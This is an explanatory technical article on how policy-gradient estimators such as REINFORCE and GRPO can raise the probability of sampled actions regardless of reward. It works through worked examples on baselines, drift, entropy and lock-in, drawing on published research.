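# How policy-gradient estimators can raise the probability of sampled actions regardless of reward

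## Background: how a policy learns from its own samples

Policy-gradient methods are algorithms for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards for its actions rather than from examples of correct ones. They train a model by letting it act, scoring the actions it took, and adjusting the probabilities of those actions according to the scores. Developers of language models now use them as a standard late stage of training, both to fit chatbots to human preferences and to improve models on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. The gradient estimator is the formula that turns a batch of sampled actions and their rewards into a change to the model, and small choices in it affect which behaviours become more frequent.

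### A choice between two actions

Suppose a program must repeatedly press one of two buttons, A or B. Its policy, π, gives the probability of pressing each button, such as π(A) = 0.6 and π(B) = 0.4. Each press is a random draw, or sample, from the policy.

Adjusting probabilities directly is awkward, because they have to stay between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The program therefore stores an unrestricted number for each action, its logit θ, and computes the probabilities with the softmax function:

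π(a) = exp(θ_a) / Σ_b exp(θ_b)

Equal logits give each button a probability of 0.5. If A's logit is higher by 1, π(A) is 0.73; if it is higher by 5, π(A) is 0.993. Only the difference between the logits matters, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. Because the probabilities sum to 1, making A more likely makes B less likely, even with no information about B.

After each press the program receives a reward r. The expected reward, J, is the average it would collect if it kept pressing with its present policy:

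J = π(A)·r(A) + π(B)·r(B)

If the reward is 1 for A and 0 for B, J equals π(A), which is 0.6. Training is meant to raise J. If the program had both rewards, it could calculate the gradient of J directly, but it receives only the reward for the button it pressed.

### A language model as a policy

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the network computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, the softmax turns these logits into probabilities, and the model draws one token and appends it to the text. In reinforcement learning terms, the situation is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025, *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*). Many implementations instead treat the whole response as one action, according to Lambert's textbook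 *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The two descriptions are consistent because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A response that the model samples for a given prompt is called a rollout.

The reward usually arrives once, when the response is complete. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, it comes from a reward model, a second network typically trained on comparisons between answers to the same question. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the answer. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the common version, in which a response gets a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the correct one and 0 otherwise.

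A language model differs from the two-button example mainly in scale. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 possible ten-token replies, and training tries only a tiny fraction of them. The model learns from reward only through the responses it happens to produce.

### The REINFORCE estimator

The standard way of learning from such samples goes back to Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. He called the method REINFORCE, an acronym for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility". In present-day notation, after the model has sampled an action a, its parameters change by

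η · w · ∇ log π(a)

The nonnegative factor is the learning rate η, which sets the step size. In the simplest version, the weight w is the reward. The last factor is the score, the gradient of the log-probability of the sampled action. Lambert describes the score as the direction in parameter space that makes the action more likely, and the weight as a measure of how good the action was. A positive weight moves the parameters along the score and makes the action more probable, while a negative weight does the opposite.

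It is not obvious that this should raise the expected reward, since the rule uses one action at a time and J depends on all of them. The argument takes two lines. The gradient of J is a sum over every action of its reward times the gradient of its probability:

∇J = Σ_a r(a) ∇π(a)

Nobody can compute this sum for a language model. But the chain rule gives ∇π(a) = π(a) ∇ log π(a), and therefore

∇J = Σ_a π(a) · r(a) ∇ log π(a)

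The right-hand side is an average of r(a) ∇ log π(a) over actions drawn from the policy itself, so the model can estimate it by sampling. The logarithm corrects for how often each action is drawn, because ∇ log π(a) = ∇π(a)/π(a). An action with a probability of 1% appears on average in one draw out of a hundred, but its gradient is divided by 0.01, which exactly offsets its rarity.

Williams proved that if every parameter has the same learning rate η, the average update equals η times the gradient of expected reward. If the learning rates differ but are all positive, the average update still points in a direction that increases expected reward, unless the gradient is zero. Williams acknowledged that this result does not establish where a long run of updates ends up, and that he had no general theory of convergence. The result also concerns the average over all the samples the policy might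 have drawn, whereas a real update uses only the samples it did draw.

For a reward that comes at the end of many steps, Williams gave an episodic version of the rule, which adds up the scores of all the steps and multiplies the sum by the reward. Training on whole responses works the same way, so every token of a correct solution gets the same weight, whether it is part of a filler phrase or the step that solved the problem. Williams described this as spreading credit or blame uniformly over the past, and found the episodic rule especially slow.

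### The update for a softmax

When the parameters are the logits themselves, the score has a simple form. The log-probability of the sampled action is θ_a − log Σ_b exp(θ_b). Its derivative with respect to θ_a is 1 − π(a), and with respect to any other logit θ_b it is −π(b). One REINFORCE update therefore makes these changes:

θ_a changes by ηw(1 − π(a)) for the sampled action a

θ_b changes by −ηwπ(b) for every other action b

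Williams derived the update for a policy with two actions, 0 and 1. A single parameter changes in proportion to y − p, where y is the sampled action and p is the probability of sampling 1.

Suppose there are three actions and the model samples C, the least likely. With a learning rate of 0.1, the update has the following effects for weights of +1 and −1.

| Action | π before | Logit change, w = +1 | π after, w = +1 | Logit change, w = −1 | π after, w = −1 |
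|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | −0.05 | 0.484 | +0.05 | 0.516 |
| B | 0.300 | −0.03 | 0.296 | +0.03 | 0.303 |
| C (sampled) | 0.200 | +0.08 | 0.220 | −0.08 | 0.181 |

This calculation does not use the rewards of A and B. C's logit rises by 0.08 whether A would have earned nothing or five times as much as C. The sign of C's weight determines the direction of the update. The size depends on both the weight and C's probability before the update. If that probability had been 0.99, the same weight would have added only 0.001 to C's logit.

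The rule agrees with the theorem in the two-button example, where the reward is 1 for A and 0 for B. The program presses A 60% of the time, and when it does, A's logit rises by 0.4η. The other 40% of the time it presses B, and the logits don't change because the weight is 0. The average rise in A's logit is therefore 0.24η, which is η times the derivative of J with respect to that logit, π(A)(1 − π(A)) = 0.24.

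A language model computes the logits for every token in every context from shared network weights, so changing one token's logit in one context will shift others as well. Theorists often leave this out of their analysis. Park and colleagues, for instance, analyse a "tabular" softmax, which has an independent logit for each pair of situation and action, because the full training procedure is hard to treat mathematically. Experiments are needed to find out how far such results carry over to real networks.

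### Baseline and advantage

A raw reward is a poor weight because it doesn't show how a response compares with others. The usual remedy is to subtract a reference value, the baseline b, so that the weight is w = r − b. A response with a reward of 0.7 then becomes more likely if the baseline is 0.5 and less likely if it is 0.9.

Williams's original REINFORCE algorithm included a baseline (the "offset" in the acronym). His theorem holds for any baseline that does not depend on the action just sampled, because such a baseline changes individual updates but not their average. Lambert explains that individual updates are noisy because they rest on a small number of randomly generated rollouts. A good baseline reduces this noise, and the simplest choice is an average of recent rewards. Williams acknowledged that his analysis gave no grounds for preferring one baseline to another, but he reported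 from extensive experiments that an adaptive baseline could greatly speed up learning and sometimes changed its course altogether.

The advantage of an action is how much better it does than the policy's average in the same situation. Formally it is

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where Q(s, a) is the expected reward after taking action a in situation s, and V(s) is the expected reward from s when the policy chooses the action. If every action earns the same reward, every advantage is zero, and an estimator that used the exact advantages as weights would leave the policy alone. In practice nobody knows Q or V exactly. Papers on language-model training generally use the word "advantage" for whatever estimate serves as the weight, and the estimates differ from one algorithm to the next.

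### PPO and GRPO

Plain REINFORCE takes one gradient step on a batch of samples and then needs a fresh batch, which takes a lot of compute when each sample is a long piece of text. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO to take several steps on the same batch. PPO tracks the importance ratio, the current probability of a sampled action divided by its probability at the time of sampling, and uses clipping to remove the incentive to push that ratio outside a band around 1. In the paper's tests on simulated robots, a band from 0.8 to 1.2 did best. PPO usually takes its baseline from a value function, a learned estimate of V, which for a language model tends to be a second network about as large as the first.

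*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a mathematical language model, introduced GRPO, which does not use the second network. The model answers each question many times (64 in the original training run), and these answers form a group. The advantage of an answer is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. GRPO uses the same ratio and clipping as PPO.

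### Selected or merely sampled

A trained model may begin to use a phrase or method of solution more often even if the reward did not favour it. In the softmax update, a positive weight raises the probability of whatever action the model sampled, and the weight may be positive for reasons unrelated to the action's merits. A missing baseline is one possible cause of such increases, and clipping may be another. Chen and colleagues replaced the answer check with a fair coin flip, so that each response earned 1 or 0 at random, regardless of its content. Every policy then had the same expected reward, yet training with clipping made the models' outputs more deterministic. Park and colleagues also attribute part of the loss of variety in reinforcement learning to the clipping rule, separately from the reward.

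A behaviour may become more frequent in training because the reward selected for it or because it was sampled. Reward curves and samples from the finished model cannot distinguish these explanations in a particular case, because both predict that the behaviour becomes more common. The answer depends on how the estimator computes its weights and how it applies them over many updates.

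## One update compared with the average update

Suppose every action earns the same positive reward, so the rewards give no reason to prefer one action over another. A REINFORCE update weighted by this reward still always raises the probability of the action the model sampled. Yet the average change to the logits, taken over all the actions the model could have sampled and weighted by their probabilities, is exactly zero. Both results follow from the softmax update.

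### What one sample does

When the model samples action a with weight w, the softmax update increases the gap between its logit and that of any other action b, θ_a − θ_b, by

ηw(1 − π(a) + π(b))

The bracket is always positive, so a positive weight raises *a* relative to every other action, and the probability of *a* must increase. This holds for any step size, regardless of the rewards the other actions would have earned.

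An update that makes the sampled action more probable need not make every other action less probable. With π = (0.05, 0.94, 0.01) and ηw = 0.1, sampling the first action raises its probability to about 0.060 and lowers the second action's to about 0.929. The third action's probability also rises, from 0.0100 to about 0.0109, even though it wasn't sampled, because the second action loses more probability than the first gains.

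### The average over all samples

Take three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a learning rate of 0.1, and a reward of 1 for each. One update can then go in three ways:

| Sampled action | Probability of this sample | Change in θ_A | Change in θ_B | Change in θ_C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | +0.05 | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| B | 0.3 | −0.05 | +0.07 | −0.02 |
| C | 0.2 | −0.05 | −0.03 | +0.08 |
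| Weighted average | | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every row changes the policy, but each column averages to zero. To see that this is no accident of the numbers, let every action earn a reward c. With probability π(a) the model samples a and adds ηc(1 − π(a)) to its logit. With probability 1 − π(a) it samples something else and subtracts ηcπ(a). The expected change is

π(a) · ηc(1 − π(a)) − (1 − π(a)) · ηcπ(a) = 0

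A more general proof covers neural networks as well as tables of logits. The expected score is

Σ_a π(a) ∇ log π(a) = Σ_a ∇π(a) = ∇ Σ_a π(a) = ∇1 = 0

The probabilities add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so changing the parameters cannot change their total. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter of an online course on reinforcement learning, uses this to prove the expected grad-log-prob lemma, and derives from the lemma that a baseline does not change the expected update. The proof requires that the current policy draw the samples and that the weight not depend on which action was sampled. It applies only to a step taken from that same policy, so it does not cover a second step on the same samples.

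When the rewards differ, the same bookkeeping gives a general formula. The model adds ηr(a)(1 − π(a)) to a's logit when it samples a, and subtracts ηr(b)π(a) when it samples some other action b. Weighting each case by its probability and collecting terms gives

expected change in θ_a = ηπ(a)(r(a) − J)

where J is the expected reward under the present policy. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, use this formula as the update rule for a "bandit", the textbook name for a problem with one situation and one choice. An action's logit rises on average only if the action earns more than J. If all rewards are equal, each of them equals J and nothing moves on average. The same goes for a reward drawn by chance, independently of the action, because every action then has the same mean reward.

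Sampling an action can raise its probability even when the average update lowers it. If the three actions in the table, A, B and C, have rewards of 1, 2 and 5, all the weights are positive, so A's probability rises every time the model samples it, which is half the time. But the expected reward J is 2.1, so the expected change in A's logit is 0.5 × (1 − 2.1) = −0.55 times the learning rate. Samples of B and C have larger weights, and on average they lower A's logit by more than samples of A raise it.

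Mei and colleagues proved that when a program follows the exact gradient, with no sampling, the gap between its expected reward and the best achievable value shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t steps. Under a constant reward, their procedure would never leave its starting point, whereas REINFORCE without a baseline would move at every step. Their theorem therefore describes the path of the expected update, and a training run that uses sampled updates can deviate from that path.

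### Nine small steps up and one large step down

An example with two actions shows how the more probable one can rise on most updates yet gain nothing on average. Suppose action A has probability 0.9 and action B has 0.1, and ηw = 1 whichever the model samples. That step is far larger than any used in practice, but it makes the numbers easy to see.

If the model samples A, A's logit rises by 0.1 and B's falls by 0.1, so the gap between them grows by 0.2. If it samples B, B's logit rises by 0.9 and A's falls by 0.9, and the gap shrinks by 1.8. The average change in the gap is

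0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 1.8 = 0

A single update raises A's probability to about 0.917 nine times in ten and lowers it to about 0.598 once in ten. But the mean probability after the update is 0.9 × 0.917 + 0.1 × 0.598, or about 0.885, which is slightly below where it started.

"The favourite usually goes up" is thus true, and "the favourite goes up on average" is false.

### The argument from frequency

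A policy samples its common actions more often than its rare ones. With a positive weight, each sample raises the probability of the sampled action, so common actions are raised more often. This alone does not show that training makes them more common regardless of reward.

Both premises are true, but the conclusion follows only if every increase is the same size, an assumption the argument leaves out. In the example, A receives nine times as many increases as B, but each of B's is nine times as large. The sizes differ because the softmax update contains the factor 1 − π(a), which is small when an action is already near certain. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) derives the same factor for a sampled token in GRPO, assuming that clipping has no effect and that the policy has changed little since the token was sampled.

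With more than two actions, the sizes of the increases are not exactly inversely proportional to the actions' frequencies. In the table above, the model samples A 2.5 times as often as C, but C's increase is only 1.6 times A's. The argument also leaves out the decreases. A decreases by 0.05 whenever the model samples another action, while C decreases by only 0.02. A common action increases more often but also decreases by more when the model samples something else, and these changes cancel exactly on average.

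*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that random rewards could improve a language model's mathematics scores. Before training, the model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run it, and answers with code were more often correct. In a set of slides also titled *Spurious Rewards* (2025), the researchers describe as "intuitive (but inaccurate)" a version of the frequency argument, in which random rewards favour code because code is more common and so is rewarded more often. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so a reward of 0 becomes a penalty. If 13 of 20 answers contain code, a fair coin rewards six or seven of them on average and penalises the others. The paper similarly rejects the suggestion that random rewards work because most of the rewarded answers are correct, since most of the penalised answers are correct too.

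That reply relies on negative weights and is right for GRPO, but the frequency argument fails even without them. If the researchers had used the raw rewards of 1 and 0 as weights, no answer would have received a penalty, but the expected update would still have been zero because frequent small pushes balance rare large ones. The increase in the frequency of code in those runs must have come from another part of the procedure or from chance during the run.

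### A push, a drift and a bias

The claim that training raises an action's probability regardless of reward may be about one update, a run, or the average update. The evidence for each is different.

A push occurs in a single update, when the model samples an action, the weight is positive, and the update raises that action's probability. With a softmax over independent logits and one sample per update, a positive weight always has this effect. We can't infer from a push where the policy will be a thousand updates later.

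Drift is the accumulated effect of the updates made in a particular run. Each update has an average of zero, but this does not make later updates cancel earlier ones. For example, if two actions start equally likely, ηw = 1 and the model samples A first, the logit gap becomes 1 and A's probability rises to 0.731. The next update moves that probability to 0.823 if the model samples A again, or to 0.386 if it samples the other action. Weighted by their probabilities, the two possible logit gaps average exactly 1, the same as after the first sample. The policy therefore has no tendency to return to its starting point, and A's early gain lasts until later samples happen to reverse it.

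The same process occurs in small biological populations, where one of two equally fit variants can spread because each generation is a random sample of the last. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), which analyses GRPO with noisy rewards, draws this comparison. A group of G rollouts gives only an estimate of the averages that the theory uses, so the policy fluctuates around its expected path. The typical fluctuation is proportional to the learning rate and to 1/√G. For an action of probability p, the variance of its frequency in the group is p(1 − p)/G, which approaches zero as p approaches 0 or 1. A policy that has come close to always choosing one action therefore rarely samples others and changes slowly.

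In the extreme, drift becomes lock-in, where the policy settles on an action because the model sampled it early. Lock-in is not inevitable, even without exact gradients. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) recounts a 2024 proof by Mei and other researchers that sampled softmax updates with a separate logit for each action eventually converge to the best action at any constant learning rate. But convergence can take a long time, and a language-model run stops after some hundreds or thousands of steps.

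A bias is a non-zero expected update where the reward gives no reason for one. It takes more than luck to produce it, because the cancellation proof has to fail somewhere. The samples may come from a different distribution, for example, or a rule may discard some updates and keep others. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (2026) gives a case of this kind. Adding a constant to all the advantages has no first-order effect on entropy when the policy itself draws the samples, but it moves the policy towards or away from the sampler when the two differ. (The word "drift" in its title refers to such a systematic movement, which counts as a bias in the terms used here.)

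Repeating a run with different random seeds helps to tell drift from bias. If the starting policy is even, drift will raise the probability of A in some runs and B in others, while a bias will keep raising the same one. If the starting policy is uneven, counting runs can mislead. After a single update in the 0.9/0.1 example, the favourite would rise in nine runs out of ten, which would look like strong evidence of a bias, even though the average logit gap across the runs would show no bias.

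### Why zero-mean noise still has an average effect

The favourite's mean probability fell to 0.885 even though the average change in the logit gap was zero, because the softmax is curved. When A is at 0.9, it has little probability left to gain, so widening the gap raises its probability by less than narrowing the gap by the same amount lowers it.

For small steps a Taylor expansion gives the size of the effect. Let p be the favourite's probability and δ the random change in the gap, with a mean of zero. The first-order term then averages to zero as well, and the leading term that remains is

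expected change in p ≈ ½ · p(1 − p)(1 − 2p) · E[δ²]

For a REINFORCE update with the same weight w for both actions, E[δ²] = 4(ηw)²p(1 − p). At p = 0.9 and ηw = 1, the approximation gives a fall of 0.013 in the mean probability, while the exact fall is 0.015. The factor 1 − 2p is negative when p > 0.5 and zero when p = 0.5, so sampling noise lowers the mean probability of a favoured action but doesn't shift that of an even policy. The effect is second-order, so it scales with the square of the learning rate. Cutting ηw from 1 to 0.1 makes the logit steps ten times smaller and the fall in mean probability more than a hundred times smaller, at about 0.00013.

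Entropy has a second-order change of its own. Since it is highest for an even policy and the favourite's mean probability falls, one might expect entropy to rise on average. But noise also scatters the outcomes, and scatter lowers average entropy: two policies at 0.6 and 0.8 have less entropy between them than two policies at 0.7. With two actions, the net result is

expected change in entropy ≈ −½ · p(1 − p) · Φ · E[δ²]

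Φ = 1 + (1 − 2p) · log(p / (1 − p))

Chen and colleagues derived this Φ for GRPO with coin-flip rewards and no clipping. It is positive when p lies between 0.176 and 0.824. Entropy therefore falls on average while the favourite's probability is below about 0.824, because the scatter dominates, and rises on average above that point. An earlier formula, which kept only the first-order term, estimated the change in entropy from the covariance between an action's advantage and its log-probability. Under random rewards this covariance is zero, so the formula gives no change in entropy.

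Chen and colleagues analysed a natural-gradient step rather than plain REINFORCE. The step multiplies each action's probability by the exponential of η times an estimated advantage, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The estimate divides by the action's probability, so rare actions again receive larger pushes. The average change in entropy is −c_G Φ η², with c_G = (1 − 2^(1−G))/(2G) for a group of G rollouts. With 16 rollouts c_G is about 0.031, and it is smaller for larger groups. The threshold of 0.824 also applies to plain REINFORCE because it depends only on how entropy curves as the logit gap changes. The strength of the effect differs, since REINFORCE steps become small on average as the policy approaches certainty.

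These are averages, and a single run can easily differ from them. In the 0.9/0.1 example, which is above the threshold, entropy falls from 0.325 to 0.287 with probability 0.9 and rises to 0.674 with probability 0.1, so the mean rises only from 0.3251 to 0.3256. Chen and colleagues also simulated two-action training ten times from a fairly even policy and ten times from a skewed one. Entropy grew only in the runs that started from the skewed policy.

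With more than two actions there is no single threshold. The general expression is

Φ(π) = K − 1 + Σ_a log π(a) − K Σ_a π(a) log π(a)

where K is the number of actions. It turns negative when the policy is skewed enough, as it often is when many actions have tiny probabilities. To see where a real model stands, Chen and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer each of 500 mathematics questions 64 times and estimated Φ from the probabilities of the answers. It was negative for 358 of the questions, so for most of them random rewards without clipping should raise entropy. Sixty-four answers are a minute part of what the model could write, and the count is best read as a rough indication. It does agree with the rising entropy that the researchers saw when they trained this model on random rewards with clipping switched off.

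Zero-mean noise can therefore raise or lower a policy's entropy on average, even though it does not change the expected update to any logit. So a steady fall in entropy across many runs does not by itself show that the expected update was biased.

### Rare tokens in a shared network

The cancellation proof still holds when the logits come from shared network parameters. The expected score is zero for every parameter, so the average update is zero if every sample has the same weight w. But the guarantee about a single update is weaker.

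For a single sample with a positive weight w, an update along the score with a small enough step size η raises the log-probability of the sampled action by about ηw times the squared length of the score, which cannot be negative. But a training batch contains hundreds of thousands of tokens, and each token's update also shifts the probabilities of others. A token with a positive weight can therefore become less probable if the other updates lower its probability by more than its own update raises it.

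Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* that the size of a single token's gradient, measured at any layer, lies between two bounds proportional to |w|(1 − π), where π is the token's probability. The proof assumes that each layer neither stretches nor shrinks small changes beyond fixed limits. The factor 1 − π from the softmax table therefore also appears in the bounds at every layer. At equal weights, the bounds for a token with a probability of 0.1 are nine times as high as those for a token with a probability of 0.9.

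The researchers then measured the effect in a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model while training it with GRPO on logic puzzles about who is lying. They sorted the sampled tokens into four bands by probability and updated one band at a time. Updating only the tokens with probabilities below 0.25 changed the probabilities of tokens above 0.75 more than updating only the tokens above 0.75 did. In an ordinary update on all tokens, slightly fewer than half of the positively weighted tokens above 0.75 became more probable, so a positive weight predicted the direction of change for these tokens about as well as chance.

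This goes against the idea that reinforcement learning mechanically entrenches whatever is already common, at least over one update. The measurements come from ten batches, one model and one kind of puzzle, with a basic optimiser rather than the adaptive ones usually used to train language models, so the exact proportions may differ in other settings. The dependence on 1 − π is better supported because it was both proved and observed in the measured gradients.

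Yang and colleagues consider the influence of rare tokens a defect, and they have some evidence. One of their remedies multiplies each token's advantage by απ + (1 − α), which reduces the weight of rare tokens. Another updates the rare tokens before the common ones. Together, the two remedies improved a three-billion-parameter model's result on the logic puzzles by 46.2% over ordinary GRPO.

However, the expected update cancels because rare actions get larger pushes, so reducing those pushes can leave a nonzero average. For the 0.9/0.1 policy with ηw = 1, reweighting with α = 0.3, the value used for the puzzles, gives A a weight of 0.97 and B a weight of 0.73. The logit gap now grows by 0.194 when the model samples A and shrinks by 1.314 when it samples B. The average change is +0.043 in favour of A, the action that was already common, even though both actions receive the same reward. GRPO's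 centred advantages prevent this under purely random rewards, because each token's weight averages zero both before and after the reweighting. But if the weights have a positive average, the reweighting makes a balanced estimator favour frequent actions.

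## All-positive rewards and the missing baseline

Adding 10 to every reward changes every sampled update but leaves the best action and the expected update the same. This matters because the zero point of a reward scale is often arbitrary. A reward model trained on comparisons learns only how much better one answer is than another, so its scores could centre on 10 as easily as on 0.

### Rewards of 11 and 10

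Suppose two actions, A and B, are equally likely. A earns a reward of 11, B earns 10, and the learning rate is 0.01. Without a baseline, the raw reward weights each update. If the model samples A, the logit gap θ_A − θ_B rises by 0.11. If it samples B, the gap falls by 0.10. The mean change is +0.005, in favour of the better action, but the standard deviation is 0.105, 21 times as large.

With a baseline of 10.5, the weights become +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. Sampling A raises the gap by 0.005. Sampling B makes B less likely, which also raises the gap by 0.005. The mean change is the same as before, but the change no longer depends on which action is sampled.

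If the steps kept this size, n updates without a baseline would move the gap by 0.005n on average, with a typical deviation of 0.105√n. The two are equal after 441 updates, when both are about 2.2, and a deviation of that size is enough to take A's probability from 0.5 to 0.9 or to 0.1. Sampling noise therefore moves the policy a long way before the difference in reward outweighs it. With the baseline, 441 updates bring A's probability to about 0.85 in almost every run.

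For a random walk with these steps, the probability that the gap ever falls below −x is roughly exp(−0.9x). A's probability therefore drops below 0.1 at some point in about one run in seven, and below 0.01 in about one in sixty, even though A is the better action. Such runs tend to recover, but slowly, because when A's probability is 0.01, the mean change in the gap is 0.0002 per update, 25 times smaller than at the start.

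### Learning rules that only reinforce

Learning rules older than REINFORCE behave in a similar way. In *A Stochastic Learning Model of Economic Behavior* (1973), the economist John Cross described a decision-maker who becomes more likely to repeat any choice that paid something. If the payoff r lies between 0 and 1, choosing action a has these effects:

π(a) rises by r(1 − π(a))

π(b) falls by rπ(b) for every other action b

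Engineers studied a similar rule, the linear reward-inaction automaton, in which every outcome is either a success or a failure. After a success, it moves the probability of the chosen action a fraction λ of the way towards 1. After a failure it changes nothing, hence "inaction". Neither rule can make the action just taken less likely. Williams pointed out in 1992 that REINFORCE without a baseline reproduces the reward-inaction rule for two actions if the parameter is the probability p itself and the learning rate is proportional to p(1 − p).

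Now let every choice succeed, so that the reward is constant. With probability p the automaton chooses A, and p becomes p + λ(1 − p). With probability 1 − p it chooses B, and p becomes p − λp. The average new value is

p · (p + λ(1 − p)) + (1 − p) · (p − λp) = p

Each choice changes the probability p by an amount with mean zero and variance λ²p(1 − p). This variance is zero only when p is 0 or 1, so p cannot settle at a value in between. Every choice multiplies the average of p(1 − p) by 1 − λ², so the average halves about every 69 choices if λ is 0.1.

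Every run therefore ends at one action. The average of p over all runs never changes, so the share of runs that end at A equals A's starting probability. If A starts at 0.7, 70% of runs end at A and 30% at B, although both actions earn the same reward. When the rewards differ, the share of runs that end at the better action is higher than its starting probability, but under either rule a run can still end at the worse one. A smaller λ makes this rarer.

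The result carries over to softmax REINFORCE only in part. Under a constant reward, the average logit gap stays fixed but the average probability does not, so the 70% figure would not be exact. The policy also does not lock in permanently. It spends longer and longer periods almost always choosing one action, but it keeps sampling others, for reasons given in the convergence proofs below.

### What a baseline changes

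Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (2018) includes a simulation of learning with and without a baseline. The program chooses among ten actions, whose true mean rewards come from a normal distribution centred on +4, so most rewards are positive. It updates softmax logits with step sizes of 0.1 and 0.4. At both step sizes, it chooses the best action markedly more often when it subtracts the average of past rewards from each reward. Sutton and Barto note that shifting all the rewards upward does not affect the version with the baseline, because the average shifts with them.

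The usual explanation is that a baseline reduces variance, as it does in the 11/10 example. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) argued in *Beyond variance reduction* that this is incomplete. They started from the baseline that minimizes variance, which is an average of the rewards weighted by the squared length of each action's score. The variance is quadratic in the baseline, so moving the baseline up or down by ε from this minimum raises the variance equally. The two shifted baselines also give the same mean update, so neither the mean nor the variance can explain a difference in learning between them.

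In the 11/10 example, suppose A, the better action, has fallen to a probability of 0.1. The baseline that minimizes variance is then 10.9. The table gives the change in the logit gap in favour of A, again with η = 0.01.

| Baseline | If the model samples A (10%) | If it samples B (90%) | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | +0.1980 | −0.0200 | +0.0018 | 0.0654 |
| 9.9 | +0.0198 | −0.0002 | +0.0018 | 0.0060 |
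| 10.9 | +0.0018 | +0.0018 | +0.0018 | 0 |
| 11.9 | −0.0162 | +0.0038 | +0.0018 | 0.0060 |

With the baseline of 9.9, both weights are positive, so each update makes the sampled action more likely. The nine updates out of ten that sample B make B slightly more likely, and the policy moves back towards A only when it samples A. With the baseline of 11.9, both weights are negative, so each update makes the sampled action less likely, and the nine out of ten that sample B move the policy back towards A.

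Chung and colleagues call the first behaviour committal, because the policy commits to whatever it sampled, and the second non-committal. They tested both on three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, starting from a policy that chose the best action only 0.6% of the time. Several of 15 runs settled on the action worth 0.7 with ε = −½, while all of them reached the best action with ε = +½, though sometimes more slowly. A few runs failed even with the smallest-variance baseline.

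These runs used the natural policy gradient, the kind of update that Chen and colleagues analysed for random rewards. This method divides the weight by the probability of the sampled action, which makes updates on rare actions very large. With ordinary softmax REINFORCE, the effect was weaker but still visible. When training started from a uniform policy, some of the 40 runs with the low baseline had not found the best action by the end, while every run with the other baselines had.

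The size of the steps probably explains much of the difference. When a run consists of many small steps, their mean and variance largely determine its outcome, and the low and high baselines produce steps with the same mean and variance. The asymmetry in the table matters more when a few large steps can determine the outcome. Chung and colleagues found that the effects shrink at small learning rates and grow when the starting policy is unfavourable.

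They also tested a longer task, in which a simulated agent had to cross a grid of four rooms to reach a reward of 1, passing lesser rewards of 0.3 and 0.6 on the way. With the natural gradient and ε = −1, the agent settled into behaviour that reached no goal within the time limit. With the ordinary gradient, raising or lowering the baseline by the same fixed amount made little difference. When the researchers scaled the shift to the size of the advantages, the policy stayed more varied with the higher baseline but earned less reward, so delaying commitment does not always improve results.

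### Lock-in with the natural policy gradient

Chung and colleagues proved that lock-in can be permanent with the natural gradient. Their theorem covers two actions with fixed rewards of 1 and 0, one sample from the current policy per update, a constant step size α and a constant baseline b below zero. Under these conditions, the policy has a nonzero probability of choosing the worse action forever. The negative baseline makes both weights positive, and setting b to −10 gives the same weights as the 11/10 example without a baseline.

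The proof considers repeated draws of the worse action. Each draw lowers the better action's logit by at least α|b| relative to the worse action's, so the better action's probability shrinks exponentially. The chance of drawing the worse action at every step is an infinite product of probabilities, and these approach 1 fast enough for the product to stay above zero. If the better action starts at 27%, with α = 0.5 and b = −1, the theorem gives at least a 38% chance that the policy never chooses it. In simulations of 100 runs with b = −1, between 5% and 22% of the runs ended at the worse action, and the share rose with the step size.

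With three actions, even the baseline that minimizes variance can fail. Chung and colleagues constructed a case in which this baseline can lie below the second-best reward. Sampling the second-best action then raises its probability, and the policy has a positive probability of converging to it. A baseline between the best and second-best rewards has higher variance but guarantees convergence to the best action, because every sample raises that action's probability. However, the interval between those two rewards is unknown in practice.

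*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei et al., 2023) shows that the natural gradient without a baseline can fail whenever the rewards are positive, and that subtracting the policy's expected reward J prevents the failure. With or without the baseline, the variance of the update grows without limit as the policy becomes deterministic, so reduced variance cannot explain why the baseline works.

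Their explanation depends on how fast a policy can become certain of an action it samples repeatedly. Let 1 − π(a) be the probability left for all other actions after t such samples. If this probability shrinks faster than 1/t, for example as 1/t², the policy may never sample another action. If it shrinks no faster than 1/t, the policy will eventually sample another action with probability 1.

Without a baseline, each time action a is sampled, its logit rises by at least a fixed amount. If a is sampled at every step, its logit grows at least in proportion to the number of steps t, and the total probability of the other actions falls at least exponentially. With the expected reward J as the baseline, the update is weighted by r(a) − J. As the policy approaches certainty, J approaches r(a), so the weight shrinks to zero about as fast as the probability of the other actions. The logit then grows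 only like log t, and the probability of the other actions falls like 1/t, which is just slow enough that one of them is eventually sampled. In the paper's terms, the baseline works by making the updates less aggressive.

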